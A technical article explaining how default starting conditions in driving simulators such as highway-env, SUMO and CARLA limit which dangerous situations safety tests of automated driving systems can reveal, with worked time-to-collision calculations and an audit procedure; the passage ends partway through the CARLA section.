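# Default starting conditions in driving simulators and the failures they hide from safety tests

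## What a start state is and why it affects a safety test

A driving simulator is a program that moves virtual vehicles along a virtual road in small time steps. Developers of automated driving systems use simulators to look for crashes before their software drives a real car, because road driving alone takes too long. A developer would have to drive 6.6 billion kilometres to show statistically that a system for German motorways is at least as safe as a human driver, according to earlier work cited in *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations* (Neis and Beyerer, 2023). UN News (2026) reported that new international rules require manufacturers to ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria.

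ISO 34501 (ISO, 2022) calls the driving system being tested the system under test and the vehicle being observed the ego vehicle. In a simulated test, the system under test drives the ego vehicle through many short runs, or episodes. Each episode begins with a reset, in which the simulator clears the previous run and places every road user again. At each step after that, the system receives an observation and chooses an action, the other road users move, and the clock advances. The episode ends when there is a collision, the ego vehicle reaches its goal, or the time limit expires.

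The start state, or initial condition, consists of the positions, speeds, headings and surroundings of all road users at the first step after the simulator resets. The simulator uses a default for any value the tester does not set.

### From a sentence to a set of numbers

A car tested on the road encounters start states as often as they occur in real traffic, and most of them are harmless. Scenario-based testing loses those natural proportions but is faster, because the tester picks situations, builds them in the simulator and skips the uneventful kilometres in between. The tester's choices or the simulator's defaults then also determine which situations the system never encounters.

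*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes three levels for writing a scenario, which most of the field has adopted. A functional scenario is a description in words. The paper's example is a car that follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges of numbers for the lane width, the curve radius and each vehicle's position along the lane. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck is farther along the lane than the car. A concrete scenario takes one value from every range. Only a concrete scenario can run, and it becomes a test case once the tester adds pass and fail criteria.

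A logical scenario may also include probabilities. Those for the start state form the starting distribution, from which a simulator or tester draws start states. Menzel and colleagues also allow links between the ranges, such as a rule that an overtaking vehicle must be faster than the one it overtakes. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) says that practitioners have largely ignored this option. Without such links, a tester draws each speed and position independently.

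Neurohr and colleagues also point out that the original definition of a concrete scenario doesn't specify whether the fixed values describe only the start or the whole run. In OpenSCENARIO, a standard scenario language from the industry body ASAM, they describe the whole run. Its glossary, *3 Terms and definitions*, defines a concrete scenario as one that fixes every parameter at every point in time. Neurohr and colleagues keep both meanings and give them separate names. In their small example, one vehicle starts at position (−50, 100) with velocity (10, −5), so the start state is four numbers. Adding a model in which the vehicle holds its velocity for 20 seconds determines the whole path, which ends at (150, 0). A different model would produce a different path from the same four numbers.

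A safety test has to use the first meaning, because nobody knows beforehand what the system under test will do. The tester can set the start state and the rules that other road users follow, but must then let the episode run.

### The start state among the other inputs

Several other inputs also shape an episode, and a tester has to separate them from the start state to learn what effect it has. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) sorts scenario parameters into five layers: the road, the signs and signals, temporary changes such as road works, the moving objects and their manoeuvres, and the weather and light. The fourth layer combines where a vehicle is at the first step with what it does afterwards, which a tester needs to separate when studying start states.

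File formats separate the start state from later behaviour. An OpenSCENARIO file has an Init element for each road user's initial position and speed, and ASAM's *7.2 Storyboard and entities* rules out conditional behaviour inside it. A vehicle's responses to events belong in the story that follows.

| Input | When it takes effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Road, signs, road works | Before the reset, often once for a whole batch of episodes | A two-lane curve |
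| Weather and light | At the reset, sometimes with changes later | Rain at dusk |
| Positions, speeds, headings | At the reset | A truck 40 m ahead at 22 m/s |
| Behaviour of other road users | At every step | The truck brakes |
| Sensor noise | At every step | A distance reading 1 m too long |

The first two rows make up the "surroundings" in the start state. Testers often keep them fixed and change only the third row from one reset to the next.

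Sensor noise can cause failures from starts that are otherwise easy. For an intersection test, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) drew the distance and speed of both vehicles from fixed ranges and set the ego vehicle's sensor noise at a level chosen "to ensure a reasonable failure rate". The failure count from such a test depends on the noise setting as well as the starts, so comparing two sets of starts by their failure counts is valid only if the noise is the same for both.

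### Time to collision

Some start states leave the ego vehicle very little time. The most widely used measure of this is time to collision, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to Hayward in 1972. It is the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed, on the assumption that neither changes speed. For one car behind another, *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) gives the formula

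$$\text{TTC} = \frac{x_L - x_F - l_V}{v_F - v_L}$$

where $x$ is the position of a vehicle's centre, $v$ its speed and $l_V$ the vehicle length, with $L$ for the leading and $F$ for the following car.

If the centres of the two cars are 24.5 m apart and each car is 4.5 m long, the gap between them is 20 m. With the follower driving at 15 m/s and the leader at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5 m every second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. A tester who forgot to subtract the vehicle length would get 4.9 seconds.

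The time-to-collision formula has no meaning when the follower is no faster than the leader. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, sets the value to infinity whenever the predicted paths never meet. This can mislead anyone judging start states, because two cars 5 m apart, both at 30 m/s, have an infinite time to collision even though the follower would have almost no room if the leader braked. A simulator that gives all vehicles similar speeds will therefore produce long times to collision almost regardless of the gaps. *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (2023) adds that the simple version of the measure works only along a single line of travel and cannot grade near misses. Time to collision is therefore a useful first measure, but it is best read alongside the gap.

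### The failure rate as a weighted average

The reason that starts affect a test result fits into one equation:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \int P(\text{failure} \mid s_0)\; p(s_0)\; ds_0$$

Here $s_0$ is a start state and $p(s_0)$ is the starting distribution. The term $P(\text{failure} \mid s_0)$ is the chance that an episode from that start ends in failure, accounting for the other drivers' behavior, sensor noise and any randomness in the driving software. The integral multiplies the two for every possible start and adds up the products. With a finite list of starts, it is an ordinary weighted average.

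The equation follows from a fuller one in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024), which gives the probability of a whole run as a product. The first factor is the initial state distribution, and the rest cover, step by step, how the traffic moves, what the sensors report, what the driving policy does and which random disturbances occur. The failure probability is the total probability of all runs that end in failure. Grouping those runs by their first state gives the integral above.

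The software under test affects only one of the two terms, $P(\text{failure} \mid s_0)$, which is lower for a better driving system. The tester or the simulator sets $p(s_0)$. The same software can therefore have different failure rates under different starting distributions, so a failure rate means little unless the distribution is reported with it.

The choice of start state matters more when failures are spread unevenly across the possible starts, and there is good reason to expect them to be very uneven. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) describes how a fault leads to harm. For example, glare makes the camera miss the vehicle ahead, and if later stages of the software do not correct the error, the car fails to brake. Even then, somebody comes to harm only if the situation is already critical, and the paper's example is a motorway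 with a short gap to the vehicle in front. Losing sight of that vehicle for half a second may do no damage at a gap of 80 m but could cause a crash at 8 m, so a test that used only long gaps would not reveal the defect.

The rate describes real roads only if $p(s_0)$ matches exposure, which is how often a situation occurs in real driving. Car safety has long used exposure. The standard ISO 26262 grades a hazard by its exposure, its severity and how well people can control it, as Menzel and colleagues explain. The newer ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) includes the frequency and the criticality of a scenario among its criteria for evaluating test cases, and these correspond roughly to the two terms under the integral. Default starting distributions need not match exposure. Developers may have chosen them to make episodes begin tidily or to make the task suitably difficult for training.

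### Starts that never occur and starts that occur too rarely

A test can miss a dangerous start state for two reasons, which call for different fixes. The state may be outside the support of the starting distribution, which is the set of start states the distribution can produce, so running more episodes will not make it appear. Or it may be in the support but so improbable that it is unlikely to occur before the test ends.

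Suppose, as an invented example, that one episode in 1,000 in real traffic begins with a car only 8 m ahead, and that the system crashes in a fifth of those episodes and in no others. Its true failure rate is then 1 in 5,000. A test of 10,000 episodes with realistic starts would produce two crashes on average, but about 14% of the time it would produce none.

Suppose a simulator's shortest starting gap is 25 m. If we ignore what happens later in a run, its measured failure rate is exactly zero, whether the test runs 10,000 episodes or 10 billion. A second simulator does produce the 8 m gap, but in only one start out of 100,000. Its failure rate is 2 in a million, so a test of 10,000 episodes finds no failures 98% of the time, the same result as in the first simulator. Running 1.5 million episodes would cut the chance of missing the failure in the second simulator to about 5%, but only a wider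 distribution of starting gaps would reveal it in the first.

Published experiments use both listed and continuous sets of start states. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) rotates each of 18 base scenarios through four compass directions, which gives 72 start configurations. Rotation leaves the gaps and speeds between vehicles unchanged, so the 72 contain at most 18 different arrangements of traffic. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) places ten other vehicles at every reset and draws their speeds from 6 to 10 m/s, or about 22 to 36 km/h. That range contains infinitely many speeds, but no run starts with one of those vehicles travelling at 50 km/h.

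Rare failures can take many runs to find even when the test can sample the start states that lead to them. In one of its four intersection scenarios, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* needed 707 million simulated runs to collect 1,028 failures, or roughly one in 688,000. At that rate, a test of 10,000 runs would have about a 1.5% chance of producing even one.

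Testers can save time with importance sampling: they draw dangerous cases more often than they really occur, then give each one a smaller weight in the final sum to make up for it. Delecki and colleagues state that the corrected estimate is right on average provided that the altered distribution gives some probability to every failing run that can occur under the original one. The correction therefore can't account for failures that the original distribution rules out. Their own method changes only the disturbances during a run and draws the start from the original $p(s_1)$, where $s_1$ is the first state. If that distribution came from a default with no short gaps, a more efficient sampler would give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, a failure probability that leaves out short gaps. Testing from a narrow range of starts seems to be common. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer wrote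 in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) that many existing validation methods look for failures from only "a small range of initial conditions".

### Dangerous states that a run reaches later

The examples so far overstate the effect of the start state, because the situation changes during an episode. A car that starts 25 m behind another can be 8 m behind it ten seconds later because the leader braked or a third car cut in. If the future depends only on the present state (the Markov property), the danger at that moment is the same as if the episode had begun there. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) relies on this idea to calculate the probability of failure from each state, then uses those probabilities to estimate how failures come about.

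A narrow starting distribution therefore hides a failure only when episodes reach the dangerous state too rarely. Suppose that in the simulator with the 25 m minimum, ordinary traffic closes the gap to 8 m in one episode out of 1,000, and the system again crashes in a fifth of those cases. Ten thousand episodes then produce two crashes on average, the same as with realistic starts. If traffic closes the gap in only one episode out of 100,000, the test again has a 98% chance of recording no crashes.

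Whether danger arises after the start depends largely on the length of the episode and on the other drivers. A short episode leaves less time for a dangerous situation to develop, and cautious drivers also make one less likely. In the *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* study, the other cars predict their own paths two seconds ahead and yield to vehicles they might hit. Neis and Beyerer report that common traffic simulators such as SUMO exclude collisions between their vehicles by design. When vehicles start far apart and the other drivers behave this way, dangerous states may be rare throughout the episode.

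Starting a test in a given state can differ from reaching that state by driving, because many driving systems keep a memory, such as where each nearby car has been over the past second, and a reset clears it. A system started in an 8 m gap may fail because it has had no time to observe the other car, but it might cope if it had tracked the car as the gap shrank. The two cases match only if the state includes the memory as well as the positions and speeds.

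A tester can check how far episodes move from their start states by recording the smallest gap and the shortest time to collision in each one. If 10,000 episodes start with gaps above 25 m and the gap never falls below 20 m, the test provides no evidence about what the system does at a gap of 8 m.

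## Reading the starting distribution out of highway-env

highway-env is a small open-source driving simulator written in Python. The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains software for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error from a reward), publishes it. The code that sets up an episode in its main task, highway-v0, is short enough for a tester to work out the limits of the starting distribution by hand and then check them by running the simulator.

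highway-v0 is a training task. Its reward favours high speed, driving in the right-hand lanes and avoiding collisions. People test on it as well. The example in Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* trains a driving policy on a faster variant of the task, then loads the policy and tests it on the same variant with the same defaults. Such a test draws its starts from the distribution the policy trained on.

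### What the configuration shows and leaves out

Farama Foundation's *Highway* defaults to four lanes, 50 other vehicles, one ego vehicle and a 40-second time limit, with one driving decision per second. Three settings look relevant to the start state. `initial_lane_id` is empty, so the ego vehicle's starting lane is chosen at random. `ego_spacing` is 2, and `vehicles_density` is 1.

A tester can print all of these settings after creating the environment, but the printout contains no starting speed and no distance in metres. The reset code hard-codes the speed limit at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the ego vehicle's starting speed at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The documentation can also be out of date. An older edition of Farama Foundation's *Highway* lists a setting called `initial_spacing`, which the reset code never uses. The only reliable way to find the starting distribution is to read the code for the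 version in use.

### How the reset places each car

The reset creates the ego vehicle first, on an empty road, in a random lane and between 175 and 184 m from the beginning of the road. It then adds the other 50 cars one at a time. For each of them, the function `create_random` in Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* does the following:

1. It picks one of the four lanes, each with the same probability.
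2. It draws a speed between 70% and 80% of the speed limit, which is 21 to 24 m/s.
3. It computes a distance from that speed, the number of lanes and a small random factor.
4. It finds the vehicle that is farthest along the road, in any lane, and puts the new car that distance ahead of it.

The distance between the centres of the two vehicles, measured along the road, is

$$d = \frac{(12 + v)\, e^{-n/8}\, u}{\rho}$$

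where $v$ is the new car's speed in m/s, $n$ the number of lanes, $\rho$ the value of `vehicles_density`, and $u$ a random number between 0.9 and 1.1.

Because of step 4, every other car starts ahead of the ego vehicle. Farama Foundation's *Kinematics*, the documentation for this function, describes the opposite, with each new car placed "behind the last vehicle in the road". The code adds to the largest position along the road, so the description is wrong unless "last" means the most recently added car and "behind" means farther from the start of the road.

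The reset also puts every car in the middle of its lane, pointing straight along it, so no episode begins with a car halfway through a lane change.

Despite its name, `ego_spacing` doesn't change the gap between any vehicles when there is only one ego vehicle. The code uses the setting only when it places an ego vehicle, and it places the first one on an empty road. Doubling the setting therefore just moves that vehicle farther down the road, and the other cars move with it. The setting affects gaps only when a tester asks for several ego vehicles. With two, the code places the first ego vehicle and 25 cars, then the second ego vehicle at least 40 m ahead of the foremost car, then the other 25 cars. The second ego vehicle then has traffic behind it, all of it slower than itself.

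### The shortest time to collision at reset

These rules let us calculate the most dangerous start that highway-v0 can produce, measured by time to collision. It requires the nearest car to be in the ego vehicle's lane, which happens in a quarter of resets. The formula places slower cars closer, and the ego vehicle also closes on them faster, so the smallest gap and the largest closing speed both occur when the other car is travelling at 21 m/s.

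1. The lowest speed is 0.7 × 30 = 21 m/s.
2. The lane factor for four lanes is $e^{-4/8}$ = 0.6065.
3. Before the random factor, the distance is (12 + 21) × 0.6065 = 20.02 m.
4. The smallest random factor, 0.9, reduces this to 18.01 m between centres.
5. Each car is 5 m long, so the gap is 18.01 − 5 = 13.01 m.
6. The closing speed is 25 − 21 = 4 m/s.
7. The shortest time to collision is 13.01 / 4 = 3.25 seconds.

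Integrating over the two random draws gives a time to collision below 4 seconds in only about 2% of resets. If the nearest car is in another lane, the next one is at least 36 m ahead, and the time to collision is at least 7.76 seconds.

The documentation lists a range of 23 to 25 m/s for random initial speeds, but the code uses that range only on lanes without a speed limit. Relying on the documentation and repeating the calculation with 23 m/s would give a closing speed of 2 m/s and a shortest time to collision of 7.05 seconds, more than twice the true figure.

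A collision is easy to avoid from a start at 3.25 seconds if the car ahead holds its speed. The ego vehicle has to lose 4 m/s within 13.01 m, which takes a steady deceleration of 4² / (2 × 13.01) = 0.6 m/s². Comfortable braking in the simulator's traffic model is 5 m/s². In the default setup, the system under test chooses among target speeds of 20, 25 and 30 m/s instead of controlling the brakes directly, according to Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller*. Choosing "slower" at the first step sets the target to 20 m/s, below the starting speed of every other car. The gap then shrinks by about 1.5 m before the ego vehicle is slower than the car ahead.

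Changing the settings moves these limits, sometimes in a direction that a tester might not expect:

| Setting | Smallest gap at reset | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 13.0 m | 3.25 s |
| `ego_spacing` at any value, one ego vehicle | 13.0 m | 3.25 s |
| `vehicles_density` of 0.5 | 31.0 m | 7.76 s |
| `vehicles_density` of 2 | 4.0 m | 1.00 s |
| Two lanes | 18.1 m | 4.53 s |
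| highway-fast-v0 | 15.4 m | 3.85 s |

Raising the density makes starts more dangerous, but it moves all the cars closer together at once, and above a density of about 3.6, two cars in the same lane can overlap at the start. Removing lanes makes starts safer because the lane factor grows as the number of lanes falls.

The faster variant, highway-fast-v0, has three lanes, 20 other cars and a limit of 30 seconds. It updates the physics 5 times a second, compared with 15 in highway-v0, and doesn't check whether the other cars hit each other. Its `ego_spacing` is 1.5, which has no effect on the gaps. Developers use this variant to save computing time, but its crash rates come from a different starting distribution and different traffic than those from highway-v0.

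### The first second after the reset

The figure of 3.25 seconds assumes that no car changes speed, but in this simulator the other cars often brake immediately. They follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its target speed, its distance from the car in front, and how fast it is closing that distance. Each car's target speed is its starting speed, so at the reset it does not accelerate, and it brakes if there is any car ahead of it in its lane.

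How hard a car brakes depends on its target following distance. With the constants in Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*, that target is about 44 m between centres for a car travelling at 22.5 m/s behind another at the same speed. The reset often puts cars much closer together. If it puts two successive cars in the same lane, they start 18 to 24 m apart, and the rear one begins by braking at or very near the model's limit of 6 m/s².

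In one reset out of 16, the first two cars are both in the ego vehicle's lane. The nearer one then brakes hard from the first step, usually falling below 20 m/s within a second unless it changes lane. The ego vehicle's lowest target speed is 20 m/s, so it can't slow down enough to stay behind and has to change lane or keep closing in. A crash here is partly due to the start state, but also to a traffic model that begins out of balance and a set of actions that doesn't allow braking below 20 m/s. A tester should check how soon after the reset crashes happen before blaming the driving policy.

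The traffic is otherwise very uniform. The function that randomises each driver's behaviour changes only one exponent in the acceleration formula, between 3.5 and 4.5. All 50 drivers keep the same preferred distance and braking limits. None has a target speed above 24 m/s, so no car will catch up from behind with an ego vehicle that stays at 25 m/s.

### Checking the result by experiment

Reading code is error-prone, as the mislabelled documentation shows, and most simulators are too large to read in full. The second half of an audit is therefore to reset the simulator several thousand times and look at what comes out. For highway-v0 this takes a few lines:

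```python
import gymnasium as gym, highway_env

env = gym.make("highway-v0")
rows = []
for seed in range(5000):
    env.reset(seed=seed)
    ego = env.unwrapped.vehicle
    for car in env.unwrapped.road.vehicles:
        if car is not ego:
            rows.append((seed,
                         car.lane_index[2] - ego.lane_index[2],
                         car.position[0] - ego.position[0],
                         car.speed, ego.speed, car.heading))
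```

The loop never takes a driving step, so it records only start states. It reads the simulator's full list of vehicles because the driving policy's observation omits some of them. Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.abstract* limits the observation to vehicles within 200 m, and the standard observation has only five rows, one of them for the ego vehicle. With cars about 21 m apart on average, the other four rows cover only about 84 m ahead, while the 50 cars stretch over roughly a kilometre.

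The procedure has six steps, and the same ones work in any simulator that allows access to its vehicle list.

1. Write down the simulator's version and print the full configuration.
2. Reset several thousand times with different seeds, and record the lane, position, speed and heading of every road user before the first step.
3. Convert the records to quantities that matter for a crash: the gap to the nearest car ahead and behind in each lane, the closing speed and the time to collision.
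4. Plot each quantity by itself, and compare its smallest and largest values with the limits worked out from the code.
5. Plot the quantities in pairs, such as gap against closing speed.
6. Mark the regions of each plot that are empty, and go back to the code to find out whether each one is impossible or only rare.

In step 4, about 100 of the 5,000 resets of highway-v0 should have a time to collision below 4 seconds. The shortest should be about 3.3 seconds, slightly above the minimum possible value of 3.25, because random sampling rarely produces the exact extreme. A time below that minimum, such as 2.9 seconds, would mean that the tester misunderstood the code or that the installed version differs from the source they read.

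A plot of how far ahead the other cars start shows empty ranges that are easy to miss in the formula. The nearest car is always 18.0 to 24.0 m ahead of the ego vehicle, centre to centre, the second 36.0 to 48.0 m, and the third 54.0 to 72.1 m. No car in any lane starts between 24 and 36 m ahead, or between 48 and 54 m. These are ordinary distances in the middle of the range the simulator seems to cover, and a tester who recorded only the smallest and largest distances would report them as tested.

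Some combinations of starting values also never occur, even though each value occurs on its own. The nearest car's speed ranges from 21 to 24 m/s and its distance from 18.0 to 24.0 m, but a car at 24 m/s is never closer than 19.7 m, and a car at 21 m/s is never farther away than 22.0 m.

Step 6 needs the code because a sample can't prove that something is impossible. If a type of start doesn't appear in 5,000 independent resets, its probability is below about 0.06%, with 95% confidence (the usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of resets). That leaves room for starts that occur once in 10,000 episodes. For highway-v0, the code shows that all of the following have a probability of exactly zero:

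- a car behind the ego vehicle or next to it
- a car that is stationary, or slower than 21 m/s
- a car as fast as the ego vehicle or faster
- a gap of less than 13 m in the ego vehicle's lane
- an ego vehicle that starts at any speed other than 25 m/s
- a car that is off-centre or turned in its lane

A tester should repeat the audit after changing versions or switching to another implementation. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026), which run to version 1.12.1 of August 2026, list no change to how highway-v0 places cars, though they list changes to other environments. EnvPool, a library that runs many simulations in parallel, has rewritten highway-env in C++. The tests in EnvPool's *Highway* compare the ego vehicle's observations with the original's only on a road without traffic. They also compare some pictures of traffic just after a reset, but this doesn't establish that the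 two versions have the same starting distribution.

### Merge, intersection and roundabout

The other environments in highway-env look more varied than a straight road, but most of them have narrower starts. The merge environment is the extreme case, because its reset code contains no random numbers for positions or speeds. Farama Foundation gives every vehicle a constant:

| Vehicle | Position along its road | Speed |
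|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle, right lane | 30 m | 30 m/s |
| Car ahead in the right lane | 70 m | 31 m/s |
| Car ahead in the left lane | 90 m | 29 m/s |
| Car behind in the left lane | 5 m | 31.5 m/s |
| Car on the entry ramp | 110 m | 20 m/s |

The merge environment has only one start state, so 10,000 episodes all begin from the same situation. The car directly ahead is 1 m/s faster than the ego vehicle, so the time to collision in the ego vehicle's lane is infinite. Unlike highway-v0, the merge environment includes a faster car behind the ego vehicle, but that car always starts in the same place.

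The intersection environment has more randomness, mostly around a few fixed values. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env*, the ego vehicle always arrives from the south at 10 m/s and turns left by default. Its starting position along the 100 m approach road is normally distributed, with a mean of 65 m and a standard deviation of 5 m.

The reset places the other traffic in two stages. It first makes nine attempts to add a car on a randomly chosen approach, each with a 60% chance of going ahead, and lets that traffic drive for three seconds. It then adds a "challenger" that drives straight across. The challenger starts at 65 m, with a standard deviation of only 10 cm, and its speed is exactly 8 m/s. At their starting speeds, the ego vehicle would reach the end of its approach road after about 3.5 seconds and the challenger after about 4.4.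 The developers seem to have chosen these numbers to make the two meet, so a typical start is more demanding than one in highway-v0, but the conflict is nearly the same every time.

The code also removes starts that might be dangerous. After placing the ego vehicle, it deletes other cars within 20 m, with the comment "Prevent early collisions". The code chooses the challenger's approach road at random, so in about a quarter of resets the challenger starts on the ego vehicle's own road, almost always within 20 m. The code normally deletes it, which leaves the episode without a challenger. In the July 2026 code, the loop deletes cars from the same list it is looping over, so Python skips the car after each deletion. A nearby car could occasionally remain as a result. The release notes for version 1.12.1 include a fix for this kind of error, so a test that ran before the fix could include a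 few close starts that later versions exclude.

The intersection also shows that the difference between an impossible start and an improbable one can matter little in practice. The speeds of ordinary cars come from a normal distribution with a mean of 8 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so a car at 15 m/s is possible, but that speed is seven standard deviations above the mean and would come up about once in 800 billion draws.

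In the roundabout environment, the ego vehicle always starts 125 m along its approach road at 8 m/s. Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.roundabout_env* places four other cars around fixed points, three in or close to the ring and one on another approach road. Their positions vary around those points with a standard deviation of 2 m, and their speeds average 16 m/s with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. Their destinations are random, so the traffic spreads out after the start, but the number of cars and the points they start around never change.

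A newer version, roundabout-generic, places five cars at uniformly random positions along several roads, requiring only that their centres be at least 7 m apart. This distribution is much wider, but the ego vehicle's position and speed are still constant. The other cars also never start on four of the ring's eight segments or on the ego vehicle's approach road, so no episode starts with a car waiting to enter the roundabout in front of the ego vehicle or with one close behind it.

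Merge, intersection and roundabout each have more than one version. In the older versions, cars failed to notice vehicles on the next segment of road, so they crashed more often than they should. Highway-env 1.12 added new versions that fix this and kept the old ones so that earlier results could be reproduced. Farama Foundation's *Merge* recommends merge-v1 for new experiments. In merge and roundabout, the fix changes only what happens after the start. In intersection, it can also change the starts, because traffic drives for three seconds under the old or new rules before the ego vehicle appears.

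## How SUMO, CARLA, MetaDrive and log-based simulators start an episode

Highway-env limits its starts with a few lines of arithmetic in its reset code, and other simulators do so differently. SUMO holds back any vehicle that would enter too close to another, CARLA puts stationary cars at marked points on a map, and MetaDrive generates the same road every time unless the tester asks for more roads. Log-based simulators start episodes from moments in recorded traffic.

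### SUMO delays vehicles that would start too close

SUMO is an open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center. Planners use it to study traffic across whole cities, and developers of driving systems use it to supply the traffic around an ego vehicle. Each vehicle has its own departure time, so the roads fill up gradually instead of a single reset placing every vehicle at once. The start state of a test therefore depends on when the tester inserts the ego vehicle, or on when the system under test takes control of it.

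If a tester specifies only a route and a departure time, SUMO uses the defaults in its *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes*. The vehicle always starts at rest, centered in the rightmost lane it may use, with its rear at the beginning of the road. If the tester asks for a number of vehicles per hour, SUMO spaces their departures equally, though other settings make the intervals random.

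Before a vehicle enters, SUMO checks that:

- the vehicle and its minimum gap do not overlap another vehicle or that vehicle's minimum gap
- the vehicle is at a safe distance from the one ahead
- any vehicle behind is at a safe distance from it
- it can brake for junctions where it has to give way
- it can brake for its scheduled stops

If any of these conditions fails, SUMO puts the vehicle in a queue and tries to insert it again in later time steps. The simulation continues without an error, and by the time the vehicle enters, the dangerous arrangement of traffic has gone.

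What counts as a safe distance depends on the car-following model, the formula that controls how a vehicle reacts to the one in front. SUMO's default comes from the work of Stefan Krauß, whose drivers keep enough room to stop if the car ahead brakes. When the follower is at least as fast as the leader and both can brake equally hard, a simplified version of the rule is

$$g \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2 - u^2}{2b}$$

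where $g$ is the gap, $v$ the follower's speed, $u$ the leader's speed, $\tau$ the reaction time and $b$ the braking rate. Assume a reaction time of 1 second and SUMO's default braking rate of 4.5 m/s². A car at 25 m/s behind one at 20 m/s then needs 25 + 225/9 = 50 m.

Under this rule, SUMO would reject every highway-v0 start in which the nearest car is in the ego vehicle's lane. The gap to that car is 13 to 19 m, but the ego vehicle would need at least 30 m even behind the fastest of the other cars.

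However, the rule sets no minimum time to collision, so a car travelling at 10 m/s could enter about 21 m behind a stopped car. Its time to collision would be 2.1 seconds, shorter than any in highway-v0. SUMO does exclude starts from which ordinary braking might not prevent a crash. It would exclude the earlier example of two cars 5 m apart at 30 m/s, because the follower would need a gap of 30 m.

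The check on the vehicle behind is especially important because the default speed is 0. If traffic is approaching at 25 m/s, a stationary car needs about 94 m of clear road behind it before it can enter, so it could wait a long time on a busy motorway.

SUMO delays a vehicle's departure if the tester requests a fixed speed that is unsafe. If the tester requests a random speed, SUMO may instead lower it to suit the vehicle ahead. As a result, fewer vehicles start out fast and close behind another than the tester requested, and the input file does not record the change.

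The time step can widen the gaps further. SUMO tries to insert vehicles once per step, and the default step is 1 second. Two vehicles usually can't enter at the same place 1 second apart, so the second one enters after 2 seconds. At 25 m/s, their front bumpers are 50 m apart, even if the car-following model would allow less. Shorter steps reduce this effect.

A tester can find the delayed vehicles in SUMO's trip output, which records a `departDelay` for each one. The option `--max-depart-delay` discards vehicles that wait longer than a set limit, so a tester who uses it should also compare the number of vehicles requested with the number that entered the simulation.

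### How to switch SUMO's checks off

The most precise control is the vehicle attribute `insertionChecks`. Its default is `all`, and it also accepts `none` or a list of individual checks, including `collision`, `leaderGap`, `followerGap`, `junction`, `stop` and `pedestrian`. Setting it to `collision` alone still prevents overlaps but allows short gaps:

```xml
<vehicle id="lead" type="car" route="r0" depart="0"
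         departPos="40" departSpeed="20" insertionChecks="collision"/>
<vehicle id="ego" type="car" route="r0" depart="0"
         departPos="27" departSpeed="25" insertionChecks="collision"/>
```

SUMO measures these positions at the front bumper. If both cars are 5 m long, the gap is 8 m and the time to collision is 1.6 seconds. If the leader holds its speed, the ego vehicle can avoid a crash by braking at about 1.6 m/s², but the default checks would require a gap of 50 m.

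Another method combines a fixed departure speed with the option `--ignore-route-errors`. SUMO then inserts vehicles at unsafe speeds as long as emergency braking could still prevent a collision. This allows harder starts than the default but still excludes the worst ones. The option applies to the whole simulation and also lets vehicles with broken routes enter, so it can change traffic unrelated to the test.

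A program that controls a running SUMO simulation can also move a vehicle to a chosen position with the commands `moveTo` and `moveToXY`. With any of these methods, the tester should read back the positions and speeds after the first step. SUMO's car-following model still controls every vehicle that the tester has not taken over, and it may brake a vehicle hard as soon as that vehicle is too close to another.

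### CARLA starts every car at rest

CARLA is an open-source simulator with detailed 3D graphics, and testers use it when the system under test needs camera or lidar images. The tester's script sets more of the starting conditions in CARLA than in SUMO. Many scripts copy the setup in CARLA's tutorials, so that setup is the default in practice.

CARLA's server normally loads a city-centre map called Town10. Every map has predefined spawn points, each with a position and direction, spread evenly over the roads. In the version 0.9.15 tutorial, CARLA makes 50 attempts to add a vehicle of random type at a random spawn point, then adds the ego vehicle at another random point. Because the list of points is fixed, an episode can start with one car 8 m behind another only if two of the points are that close.

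Some of the 50 attempts will fail. CARLA may fail to create a vehicle if another one is at or near the chosen point, or if the point is inside an object such as a building. The function `try_spawn_actor` then returns nothing and the script continues, whereas `spawn_actor` raises an error.

The recipe can draw the same point twice, so the amount of traffic varies. On a map with 155 spawn points, 50 random draws would reach about 43 different points on average, and the ego vehicle would then draw an occupied point about 28% of the time. Since the tutorial uses `spawn_actor` for the ego vehicle, the script would stop with an error. A tester who catches the error and draws again gets a start without a conflict, but this also removes close starts from the tests.

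CARLA's *Traffic manager*, a tutorial for version 0.9.14, avoids repeated draws by sampling spawn points without replacement. The vehicles stand still on the road until the script turns on their autopilot. The Traffic Manager, which controls CARLA's background vehicles, then makes them follow lanes, obey traffic lights and avoid collisions.

When every car starts at rest, all closing speeds are 0, so the time to collision between any two cars is infinite at the first step. Danger can arise only after the cars accelerate. If episodes are short, much of the test may consist of traffic pulling away.

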